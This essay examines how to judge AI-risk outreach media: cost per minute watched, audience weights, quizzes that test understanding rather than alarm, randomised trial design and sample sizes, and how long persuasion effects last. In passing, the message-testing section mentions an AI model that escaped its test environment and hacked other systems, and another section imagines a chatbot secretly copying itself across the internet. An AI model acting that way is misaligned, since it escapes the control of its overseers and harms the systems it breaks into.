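The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Floyd told Abramovitch that the AI 2027 video had taken about $75,000 of staff time. The retrospective's total implies $110,000 for the same work, or about $240 an hour for the 450 hours it lists. For *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd about superintelligence, a commenter estimated 4.6 million viewer-minutes, or 228 per dollar if the film cost $20,000. That figure was the size of a prize the film had won, and the commenter did not know whether the prize had covered Shepherd's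 costs.

Subtracting a project's income from its costs also distorts its score. Abramovitch put *The Cognitive Revolution*'s costs at $750,000 and its income at $500,000, so he divided its minutes by $250,000, which tripled its score. If its income had been $740,000, the same audience would have scored 75 times as high as it would without the subtraction. A podcast that breaks even has no score, because the formula divides by zero, and Abramovitch recognised that this "somewhat breaks my formulas". A project that earns money came near the top partly because he subtracted its earnings. How much money a project needs is a separate question from how much its work costs, though a donor should prefer a project that needs less.

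Some channels buy some of their views through advertising. Trazzi pointed to podcasts with about 50 likes for 20,000 views, 20 to 40 times fewer likes than he would expect from people who had chosen to watch. Abramovitch replied that the cost already includes the advertisements, and Chen suggested that more creators should perhaps advertise. Abramovitch's reply holds only if the evaluator measures watch time instead of estimating it with a script. Suppose an hour-long podcast buys 20,000 views at $0.03 each, for $600. A script that assumes people watch a third of the video counts 400,000 minutes, or 667 per dollar. If viewers leave after 15 seconds, the actual total is 5,000 minutes, or about 8 per dollar.

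### Whether every minute counts the same

The formula gives the hundredth minute the same value as the first. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million people watch for an hour, although the hour-long video produces more minutes. Abramovitch thought he might make the same choice, but he was pretty sure he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes.

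The two preferences are compatible. The commenter's preference implies that an hour of one person's attention is worth less than 25 times as much as two minutes, and Abramovitch's implies that it is worth more than about 17 to 20 times as much. A value between 20 and 25 would fit both. The formula uses 30, so by these preferences it overrates hour-long videos by 20 to 50%, which is small compared with the errors in the data.

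Michael Dickens, another commenter, thinks the value of each additional minute falls off much faster. He suggested using the logarithm of the minutes each person watches, which would make an hour worth only about six times as much as two minutes. This can't be right for very short clips, since it gives a one-minute viewing no value, but it would greatly change the comparison between long podcasts and ordinary videos.

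Dickens also ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, and AI in Context was second with 36. When Dickens took the geometric mean of views and minutes, AI in Context came first and the TikTok account fell to fifth. But he used Abramovitch's original minutes for Trazzi, and with the ninefold correction the TikTok account would be first again.

Abramovitch's best argument for long videos is that people rarely act on a clip of under a minute. Spartz added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips, which suggests that the clips have little influence on what people do. But Spartz's own income partly supports the case for shorter videos. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute video about $4, so the video that was four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. He was unsure why, but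 part of the reason is the number of advertisements YouTube shows. Another commenter thought that most of a clip's value comes later, when the platform starts recommending more AI safety videos to the person who watched it. None of them had the data needed to settle the question, which is how much viewers learned or did per minute watched.

A funder who adds up the minutes watched on five channels may also be counting many of the same people five times. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi says that the viewers he has talked to tend to subscribe to all the channels, and that he himself had gone through several interviews and videos about AI 2027. The fifth explanation of a scenario probably teaches these viewers less than the first.

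### Who chooses the weights

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high weight after asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch found most respondents at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a social event, and he accepts that this biased the sample towards people close to AI safety. Trazzi also pointed out that Miles had been making such videos for years before most of the others. The survey is some evidence that Miles's videos influenced people in the field, but much weaker evidence that a minute of his current audience's time is worth three times as much as a minute of Rational Animations' audience's time, which Abramovitch gave a weight of 4.

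Trazzi's YouTube channel got an overall weight of 0.2, a sixtieth of what Miles got, even though its second most popular video is an interview with Miles. Trazzi, who has an interest in a higher weight, thought 2.7 was fairer. Another commenter agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable, but also persuaded Trazzi to halve the fidelity score he had given his own TikTok clips.

Errors in the weights multiply. If an evaluator could be off by a factor of three on both the audience and the fidelity, the score could be nine times too high or too low. Qm also depends on the evaluator's views about strategy, so a supporter of a pause and someone who thinks a pause would be harmful should give the same video different scores. The weights have no separate term for accuracy, so a persuasive video with mistakes can score well, which matters when the video covers a disputed forecast such as AI 2027.

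Abramovitch published the spreadsheet so that others could change his weights, which he never claimed were objective. Changing them is useful because it can show why two people disagree about a channel. Quoting the final score without the weights that produced it would be a mistake.

### Decisions the metric can inform

Watch time per dollar is most useful when the projects are alike. A team can use it to compare two videos of similar length for the same audience, or to check whether its costs are rising faster than its watch time. It can also help identify unusually expensive work. Rational Animations has spent about $4.4 million and came eighth both with and without the quality weights. Its funders might still decide that its careful animation is worth the money, but they would know they were paying more per minute watched.

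This measure is much less useful for choosing between a short clip, a technical podcast and a beginner's explainer. Trazzi would compare creators only within the same category, since a clip may introduce people to AI risk while a technical podcast informs people who already work on it. He would also replace watch time with a count of the actions viewers take. Even within a category, a twofold or threefold difference may come from the weights or from missing data, so it shouldn't decide a grant on its own.

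New creators are harder still to judge. Mox cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar in its case for a three-month fellowship for 20 emerging creators. A figure from established channels leaves out the people who tried and failed. Suppose that five creators receive $100,000 each, one reaches 120 minutes per dollar and the others find almost no audience. The programme then averages about 24 minutes per dollar.

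The host of *Doom Debates*, which came last in all of Dickens's rankings, has the opposite complaint. He thinks most of his show's value lies in the chance of it becoming very popular, and that measuring reach at one point in time undervalues shows that are still building an audience. Abramovitch left growth out because every creator would predict a lot of it. Both have a point, and a funder can allow for both by giving a new channel a small grant and stating in advance what growth would justify a larger one. The existing ratio isn't enough to set the size of the larger grant, because it is an average over past spending and the next dollar may achieve less.

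A project that aims to correct a false belief needs to measure what viewers learn, which the minutes they watch don't show. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, commented that YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood anything or changed their minds, and that Abramovitch and Chen had really measured the cost per view. Another commenter compared QAVMs to the number of bed nets a charity distributes, rather than the number of malaria cases it prevents.

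## Testing whether material changes understanding and belief

A video or article can improve one outcome and leave another unchanged, so a team has to choose what to measure before it tests its material.

### Choosing the outcome

Most tests of AI-risk material measure at least one of four outcomes. Comprehension is what people know about AI and the arguments. Estimated risk is the probability they give to a catastrophe. Concern is how worried they say they are. Policy support is whether they favour a particular law or agreement.

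The six-minute animation from earlier aims to correct the belief that programmers write an AI system's behaviour line by line, so its evaluation should mainly measure comprehension. A viewer who learns that this belief is false might become more worried, because nobody fully controls the result, or less worried, if they had feared that programmers were secretly writing malicious instructions. The video would have succeeded in both cases, but a survey that measured only worry would count one as a success and the other as a failure.

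Concern doesn't reliably lead people to support any particular policy either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of the study's hypothesis. Perhaps people who expect rival states to build such weapons want their own country to have them too. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), awareness of EU rules was associated with interest in AI and a habit of looking things up, while support for regulation depended more on trust and perceived risk. A video could therefore inform its viewers without changing which laws they want.

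The Future of Life Institute (2025) scored Americans' knowledge of AI separately from their opinions and found that those with high scores were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop advanced AI. We can't tell from a poll whether learning about AI makes people more cautious or cautious people read more about it.

Message tests measure how people react to messages rather than what they learn from them. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, each respondent completed 15 rounds of picking the most and least compelling of four messages, drawn from a set of 18. This method ranks messages well, but one will always come first, even if none would change anyone's mind. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to messages about AI risk in July and August. The consultancy recommends starting with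 current problems such as jobs, then OpenAI's model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then catastrophe. This may help someone write a script, but the focus groups can't show whether the script would teach anyone anything.

### Why alarm is not understanding

Nobody knows the true risk from AI, so it is hard to say whether a higher estimate is a better one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and their mean was 16.2%. If a video moves its viewers' estimates from 10% to 20%, an evaluator who believes the risk is 50% will think the estimates have become more accurate, while one who believes it is 1% will think they have become less accurate.

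False material can also raise estimates. A video claiming that a chatbot had become conscious and secretly copied itself across the internet would probably frighten people more than a careful explanation of how developers train AI systems. If the team measured only alarm, it would conclude that the false video was better.

A campaign may still have good reasons to want people to be more concerned. If so, it should state openly that concern is its goal, measure it, and add a few questions to check whether the people who became concerned can explain why.

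### Writing questions that test understanding

A team can start with three or four statements it wants readers to be able to judge. Some should be true and others false, and each group should include statements that sound alarming and statements that sound reassuring.

| Statement | Correct answer | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers write most of a chatbot's behaviour as explicit rules | False | Reassuring |
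| Developers cannot fully predict what a new AI system will do | True | Alarming |
| Developers can train an AI system to refuse many harmful requests | True | Reassuring |
| Most AI researchers think AI will probably cause human extinction | False | Alarming |

Someone who accepts every alarming statement and rejects every reassuring one gets two of the four right, and so does someone who does the reverse. Guessing also gets two right on average. So a video that only makes people more afraid won't raise their scores.

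People can also repeat a sentence from a video without understanding it, so the quiz should include a case that the video did not mention, such as "A company finds that its chatbot flatters users. Could an engineer fix this by deleting the line of code responsible?" The team should collect answers in people's own words and have someone grade them without knowing who saw which video. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a similar task in which people wrote about AI before and after reading a briefing, and a language model marked where they described AI systems as if they were human. A team that uses a model as a grader should check a sample of its grades by hand.

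Testing people on new cases matters because they may drop a false belief without becoming better at judging the next claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at recognising it.

People can learn from the questions they answer before they see the material. For *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about chatbots' health advice, researchers began with a two-question test of AI knowledge. They left out questions about ethics so that participants wouldn't read about risks before the experiment. They chose one question by its difficulty and the other by how well it separated people who knew a lot from people who knew little. This is a sensible way to shorten a quiz, because a question that everyone already gets right can't detect an improvement.

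Even professional researchers can write a survey question with two meanings. In the first of three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Someone could believe AI is capable of causing a disaster but expect that it won't. The researchers noticed the problem and, in later experiments, asked separately what AI could do, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

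### Surveys before and after

In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory published an early attempt to measure such effects. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants ranked three events that might cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read one article or watched one video and answered again.

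The Observatory counted people as more aware if they newly mentioned AI or ranked it higher than before. By this measure, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the article or video, with an average of 40%. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran seven more surveys of 50 Americans in April 2023 and added a concern scale from 0 to 10. The best material depended on the measure. A *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the mean estimate by 11 percentage points, more than any other item, but *The Economist*'s video did slightly better on awareness and concern. A Fox News video was near the bottom on awareness and concern, yet raised the estimate by about as much as *The Economist*'s video. The Observatory suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust.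 That may be true, but the outlets also published different content. A fair test would show the same article under different outlets' names.

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study with an even simpler design. He gave each of 100 people one of four short texts and then asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Reading the text and answering the questions took about three minutes on average. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

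Wilson calls it a definitive finding that such texts can influence people's concern, but his evidence is much too weak for that. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family. Everyone read something about AI risk, so there was no control group. Participants also had to remember how concerned they had been before reading. They could choose from one answer for less concern, one for no change and three for more, so someone clicking at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. Wilson describes his effect size of 0.228 as a moderate impact on concern, but this measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, not how much reading any of them changed people's concern. Those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

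Kestin and Soares used a better measure but had the same basic problem. Soares gave a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about his and Yudkowsky's book, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies continued largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

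This pattern is plausible because newcomers have more to learn. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have remembered knowing less beforehand. About 30% of those who took the first survey did not take the second, and some may have left because the talk did not persuade them. Participants also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as support for real changes of belief, but a misleading talk could also make people more confident.

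### What these designs cannot rule out

All of these participants could guess what the researcher hoped to find. If someone asks you to list the main threats to humanity, shows you a video about AI and asks again, it is fairly obvious which answer they want. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants change their answers to fit what they think the researcher wants. An honest participant may also mention AI because it is fresh in their mind, so the Observatory's ranking question tests memory as much as belief. Kestin and Soares say that their audience may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, although the surveys were anonymous.

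People can answer the same question differently the second time even if the material has no effect, because they have thought about the question, noticed that their first number looks odd, or forgotten what it was. Clearer Thinking asked people about their general concern before and after showing them a list of possible problems with AI, to see whether taking part had changed their concern. But without a comparison group that answered twice and saw something else, a change could come from either the information or the questions.

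Recruiting only people with extreme views creates a further problem, regression to the mean. Suppose the team invites people who got every question wrong on a short quiz. Some knew more than their score suggested and were unlucky, so the group's average would rise on a second quiz even if they had watched an unrelated film about glaciers. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on whether conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, dealt with this by having a control group talk to the AI about something irrelevant, such as cats versus dogs.

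Finally, the Observatory's participants and most of Wilson's came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Being paid gave them a reason to finish the material that most people who come across a video online don't have.

### Arguments, counterarguments and a text about music

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found that these measurements can be confusing when it surveyed around 570 Americans in four rounds. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* explains that participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of 11 arguments, and then estimated it again. The arguments came from the project's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, plus a control.

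The first version included counterarguments under each argument. For example, under the argument that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, it included the reply that those goals may not be bad. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and in the main round of 500 people the average estimate rose by about 1.3%. Twenty percent of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them.

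AI Impacts' results are weak evidence that the case for AI risk stops persuading people once they hear the other side. Only 40 people were in the round with counterarguments, and AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of randomly deciding who saw them. The rise in the main round is also weak evidence that the case persuades people in the first place. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 20% to 15% would happen about one time in 15. The average in Kestin's audience rose despite his counterarguments, though Soares was there to answer them.

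The control was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments. It did badly at raising estimates, though two arguments about real dangers did worse. With about 45 people per argument, the order is mostly noise, but the result is a good reason not to treat "I found this compelling" as evidence that someone understood the argument.

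The argument that experts take the risk seriously was the least effective at raising participants' estimates. One reader suggested that this was because the text mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, while participants' average estimate was already 24%. If so, people may have lowered their estimates after learning something accurate. In Wilson's pilot, the text about expert opinion ranked second of four at raising concern, so it would be unwise to drop or promote the argument based on either study.

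The answer format also affected people's answers. They gave much lower estimates when they clicked on ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because the ranges included an option for under 1%. They changed their answers most often with the slider, where it is hard to select the same number twice. A team should use the same format for every group.

### What randomised experiments have found

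Hoes and Gilardi avoided many of these problems by assigning people at random. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments in 2024. Each participant saw either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions about one of three topics, which were existential risks from AI, its immediate harms and its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one style so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

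The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A quarter of a point is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step. This is good evidence that even a few headlines have some immediate effect. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

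The same headlines also seemed to raise ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correction. So part of the effect may be that alarming news makes AI seem more capable of every kind of harm. The control group read nothing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the headlines' content from the effect of thinking about AI for a minute.

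Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Their second experiment gave some support for this, as people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. A team that had stopped after the second experiment might have reported a distraction effect that the third did not replicate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments concern what individuals think, and that governments and funders could still be distracted.

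These experiments measured perceptions of risk, not comprehension. They tell us little about whether people would understand AI better after a six-minute video.

### Designing a sound trial

Suppose that the team wants to test its animation before releasing it. It should let a computer assign each participant at random to one of three groups:

- The first group watches the animation.
- The second group watches an unrelated video of the same length and quality, such as an animation about how glaciers form.
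- The third group watches the animation followed by two minutes of the best opposing arguments.

All three groups then take the same quiz. Because the team assigns people to groups at random, the groups should be alike on average in education, interest in AI and everything else. The glacier group also watches a screen for six minutes, so the difference between the first two groups' quiz results is the effect of the animation. To find out what its video adds to the material already available, the team could include a fourth group that watches an existing introduction to AI safety.

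Opposing arguments matter in these tests because viewers will hear them elsewhere. A critic might say that developers test their systems carefully and fix most of the problems they find. If viewers then go back to thinking that programmers write every line of code, they had not understood the explanation. If they still answer the quiz correctly but worry less, they have learned something from the video and drawn their own conclusion. The reader who commented on AI Impacts' survey suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which is also worth testing.

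The glacier video does not stop participants from guessing what the team wants to hear, because people who watch a video about AI and then get questions about AI can still work it out. Knowledge questions help, since a participant who wants to please the team still has to know the right answer. The team can also mix in questions on other subjects. *Just the Facts* took a more direct approach and told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If a similar warning did not change the animation's effect, the team could worry less that the effect came from politeness.

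Before collecting data, the team should preregister the trial, which means publishing its main outcome, number of participants and method of analysis. Otherwise the team could measure 20 outcomes and report only the one that improved. Even if the video had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant result. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, which is why they reported results corrected for the number of tests as well as uncorrected ones. A small team is better off with one main outcome.

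The team's analysis should also include everyone who was assigned to a group. If bored viewers leave halfway through the animation and only those who finish take the quiz, the remaining viewers may have known or cared more from the start.

### How many people the trial needs

Small trials often miss real effects. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

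*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²*

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group.

| Effect to detect, in standard deviations | Roughly equal to, on a question that half get right | People per group |
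|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 percentage points | 63 |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 390 |
| 0.1 | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 6,280 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. With 25 people per text, Wilson could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between two texts. With 50 per survey, the Observatory could detect about 0.56, so most of its ranking of news outlets could be due to chance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey that also tested how different arguments changed AI experts' views, had 111 participants, which would be enough to detect about 0.53 if they were split into only two equal groups. The registered plan for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* is more realistic. It has 250 people in each main group, so a comparison of two such groups could detect about 0.25.

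In the example, the animation raises the share of people who reject the false belief from 30% to 40%, and the team would need about 350 people per group to detect that effect. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people who spent about three minutes each, or $1.57 per person. At the same rate per minute, a ten-minute session with the animation and a quiz would cost about $5.20 per person, and two groups of 350 would cost about $3,700.

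That is more than a third of the animation's $10,000 budget. If the team spends $1,000, it can afford about 95 people per group and will reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more. The money may be better spent on watching ten people read the script and explain it back, which can reveal confusing passages but can't estimate the size of an effect. Several small projects could also share a trial and a control group. 80,000 Hours' video about AI 2027 cost $160,000, and at these rates a trial with 1,570 people per group would have cost about 10% as much.

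A cheaper way to gain precision is to give participants a similar quiz beforehand and adjust for what they already knew. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs about half as many participants. But participants may learn from the first quiz what to look for, so its questions should not give away the answers.

Comparing two versions of a video usually takes more people than comparing one version with no video. Suppose the animation has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and opposing arguments cut it to 0.1. The team would need 390 people per group to detect the original effect, but 1,570 per group to show that the arguments reduced it.

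### What happens when people choose what to watch

A video's average effect on everyone who comes across it online will be smaller than its effect in a trial, even if it teaches attentive viewers the same things. Nearly everyone in a trial watches to the end, while most people online never click and many of those who do soon leave.

Researchers made short videos about manipulation techniques used in misinformation and tested them in a controlled trial and on YouTube. According to the University of Cambridge, trial participants who watched the video on false dichotomies were almost twice as good as the control group at recognising that technique. The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube adverts that people could skip after five seconds. About 5.4 million people got an advert, and almost a million of them (at most 19%) watched for at least 30 seconds.

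Suppose our animation ran as an advert with the same result, and only people who stayed for 30 seconds learned anything. A 10-point effect among them would be less than 2 points among everyone who got the advert. To detect this, the team would need roughly 10,000 people per group instead of 350. If it tested only those who stayed, it could use fewer people, but they might have known more about AI than the control group before the advert.

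People who choose a video about AI risk may also have less to learn from it. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the talk could not have raised agreement by more than 7 points. If 80% of a channel's subscribers already know that programmers don't write an AI system's behaviour line by line, a video can correct at most the other 20%. A trial on a sample of the general public would overestimate the video's effect on those subscribers.

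Choice can also have the opposite effect, because people who want to watch may pay closer attention than people who are paid to. A team can test how the effect varies with interest by asking trial participants which of several videos they most want to see, then assigning the videos at random. If the AI animation teaches a lot to those who would have picked the glacier video and very little to those who would have picked the animation, the team should look for a way to reach people who aren't looking for it, such as having teachers show it in class.

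## Measuring how long the effect lasts

A project's effect can last in several ways, and each needs its own measurement. A second survey can show whether viewers still reject a false belief a month after watching a video. Attendance records can show whether viewers who joined a discussion group still go to it. The material itself may also stay accurate, and people may keep reading it, but this depends on somebody maintaining it.

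A project's effect can last longer than people's memory of its content. Someone who has forgotten everything in a video may still belong to the group it led them to. A reference site can be useful for ten years even if no visitor remembers an article for more than a week.

### Where the figure of one half comes from

The Existential Risk Observatory measured only immediate effects in its 2023 surveys on AI risk, and relied on earlier research that it took to show that about half of such effects persist. It had already used this figure when it reviewed its work in 2021, writing that 15 to 20% of people change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of these changes last. Barten later told potential donors that 34% to 50% of people newly connect AI with human extinction after reading one of the Observatory's articles, "of which about half remains over time".

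The research is probably an experiment by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), reported in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to read one of five real op-eds or nothing. Everyone then answered the same policy questions, and did so again 10 and 30 days later. The op-eds moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The gap between readers and non-readers shrank by about half in the first 10 days, according to the World Economic Forum (2018), and then changed little up to day 30. Coppock told Yale Alumni Magazine's *Influencers* that the persistence was "very weird", because earlier research did not account for it.

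The study is good, but it only weakly supports the Observatory's use of it. Coppock and his colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a policy, such as a flat tax. The Observatory's question about causes of extinction partly tests memory, and an answer people give because AI is fresh in their minds could fade much faster than an opinion. The op-ed study also stopped after 30 days, so it can't support a claim about what remains "over time". Since the Observatory had no control group, nobody knows how much of the 34% to 50% was a real effect.

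Barten's figures become 17% to 25% of readers if half of the effect remains, and 3% to 5% if a tenth remains. A donor should ask for a measurement of how much remains before relying on either range.

### Studies that questioned people again

Studies of fact-checks are probably the most relevant to a project that corrects false beliefs. Coppock and another group of researchers ran eight experiments, with 17,629 participants in total, during the 2020 US election. They first reported that 66% of a fact-check's effect on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%, and withdraws the claim that the effect was still detectable after two weeks. The 34.3% average is also misleading, because the effect had barely shrunk on one of the six issues that the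 researchers followed for that long and was no longer detectable on the other five.

The effects of television advertising seem to fade even faster. In 2006, Rick Perry's re-election campaign for governor of Texas let Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomize when its ads started in each area and how many ran (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). Washington Monthly (2012) reports that 1,000 "gross rating points" of advertising, enough for the average viewer to see the ads about ten times, raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points that week. A week later the effect was essentially zero (−0.17 points). The same article quotes Seth Hill and three colleagues, who studied the 2000 presidential election and found that 50 to 75% of the effect disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two. Another version of their analysis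 found that some effect lasted at least six weeks.

The effects of conversations have lasted longer. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had canvassers in Miami spend about ten minutes talking with voters about prejudice against transgender people. Three months later, these voters were still less prejudiced than voters who had talked to a canvasser about recycling.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found a similarly lasting effect when the persuader was an AI. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. But most participants still believed the theory afterwards, the psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News.

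*Science*, which published the study, has since warned readers about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, show that only the first of their two experiments, with 748 participants, had follow-up surveys, at 10 days and two months. The evidence for the immediate reduction is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it lasts.

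| What people received | Time until the later survey | What remained of the immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements for Perry | 1 week | Essentially nothing |
| Fact-checks | 1 week | 49% |
| Fact-checks | More than 2 weeks | 34%, but possibly nothing |
| Newspaper op-eds | 10 days | About half |
| Newspaper op-eds | 30 days | Still about half |
| Conversations with a chatbot | 2 months | Still detectable |
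| Conversations with a canvasser | 3 months | Still detectable |

It is hard to say where a video about AI risk would fall in this table. Kestin and Soares reported only two surveys of their Harvard audience, both around the time of the event. *AI X-risk in the News*, which the Observatory describes as a follow-up study, tested more articles and videos but did not survey the earlier participants again. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* claims that messages about extinction have not produced "sustained mobilization", but that concerns whether a movement has formed, and readers could remember the message without joining one.

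### Why some effects last longer than others

One explanation is that people keep an opinion longer when they have worked through reasons for it. An op-ed gives an argument and evidence, and a conversation makes people respond to them. A campaign advertisement may do little more than make a candidate look good for a few seconds. This is why Coppock and his colleagues expected the effects of full-length op-eds, which contain a lot of relevant information, to last.

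The fact-checks don't fit this explanation, because they also give people information and most of their effects disappeared within weeks. Perhaps they were too short, or perhaps people kept hearing the false claims during the election and went back to believing them. Competing messages could also explain why the effect of Perry's advertisements faded, since his opponents were campaigning too. Few people who read an op-ed about Amtrak, the American passenger railway, will have heard the other side within a month.

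These studies also differ in the outcome they measured, who took part and how closely people paid attention. To find out what makes an effect last, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time and measure the effect again later. *Just the Facts* did vary the features, comparing eight versions of the chatbot conversation among 1,297 people, but it mainly examined what produces the effect rather than what makes it last. For now, "explanations last longer than slogans" is a reasonable guess, but it is too uncertain to plan a budget around.

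### What a fading effect is worth

Suppose that an effect has a half-life of 30 days, meaning that half of it disappears every 30 days. Adding up what remains on each day gives

*total = initial effect × half-life ÷ ln 2 = initial effect × 30 ÷ 0.693*

or about 43 days of the full effect. With a half-life of one week, which is at the slow end of what Hill and his colleagues found for advertising, the total is about 10 days.

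The op-ed study suggests a different pattern, in which an effect falls to half its initial size and then stays there. The table compares the two patterns, assuming, for illustration, that the second effect falls steadily for 10 days and then stays constant for the rest of the year.

| Time since watching | Effect with a 30-day half-life | Effect that falls to half and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 79% | 50% |
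| 30 days | 50% | 50% |
| 90 days | 13% | 50% |
| 180 days | 1.6% | 50% |
| Total over one year | 43 days of the full effect | 185 days of the full effect |

A single follow-up survey after 30 days would give the same result in both cases, even though one effect is worth more than four times as much as the other over a year.

The difference matters most when a project aims at a particular date. In the running example, the animation corrects the beliefs of 10,000 people. If parliament votes on an AI law 180 days later, about 160 of them still hold the corrected belief under a 30-day half-life, compared with 5,000 under the other pattern. If the team instead releases the video 10 days before the vote, the numbers are about 7,900 and 5,000. So a team that expects its effect to fade should release the video shortly before the vote, while one that expects a lasting effect can release it earlier.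 An earlier release also has advantages, since legislators often decide well before they vote and the date may move.

Timing matters much less to a team that only wants people to be better informed, because 43 days of understanding are worth about the same in March as in September. A project can also ask people to act while the effect is strongest, since a letter someone sends on the evening they watch a video still counts after they have forgotten the video.

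### Repeated exposure and relationships

If effects fade, a team can try to renew them. Suppose a new video each month restores the full effect for the same viewers. With a 30-day half-life, the effect then falls from 100% to 50% each month and averages 72% over the year, compared with 12% for a single video. Twelve videos therefore have about six times the average effect of one, for perhaps twelve times the cost, but they also keep at least half of the effect in place whenever a vote or a news event happens.

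Trazzi argues in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that repetition does more than this. He understood more of the AI 2027 scenario each time he heard, read or watched it, and concludes that people need a lot of repeated exposure to understand arguments about AI safety fully. This is plausible for a complicated argument, but Trazzi makes such videos himself and was keen to learn, whereas a viewer who wasn't interested in the first video might not watch a second.

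Repetition alone isn't enough to make an effect last, because Perry's campaign showed the average viewer its advertisements many times and the effect was still gone a week later. A team could test whether its own reminders work by sending a random half of its trial participants a second, different video after a month, then surveying everyone a month after that.

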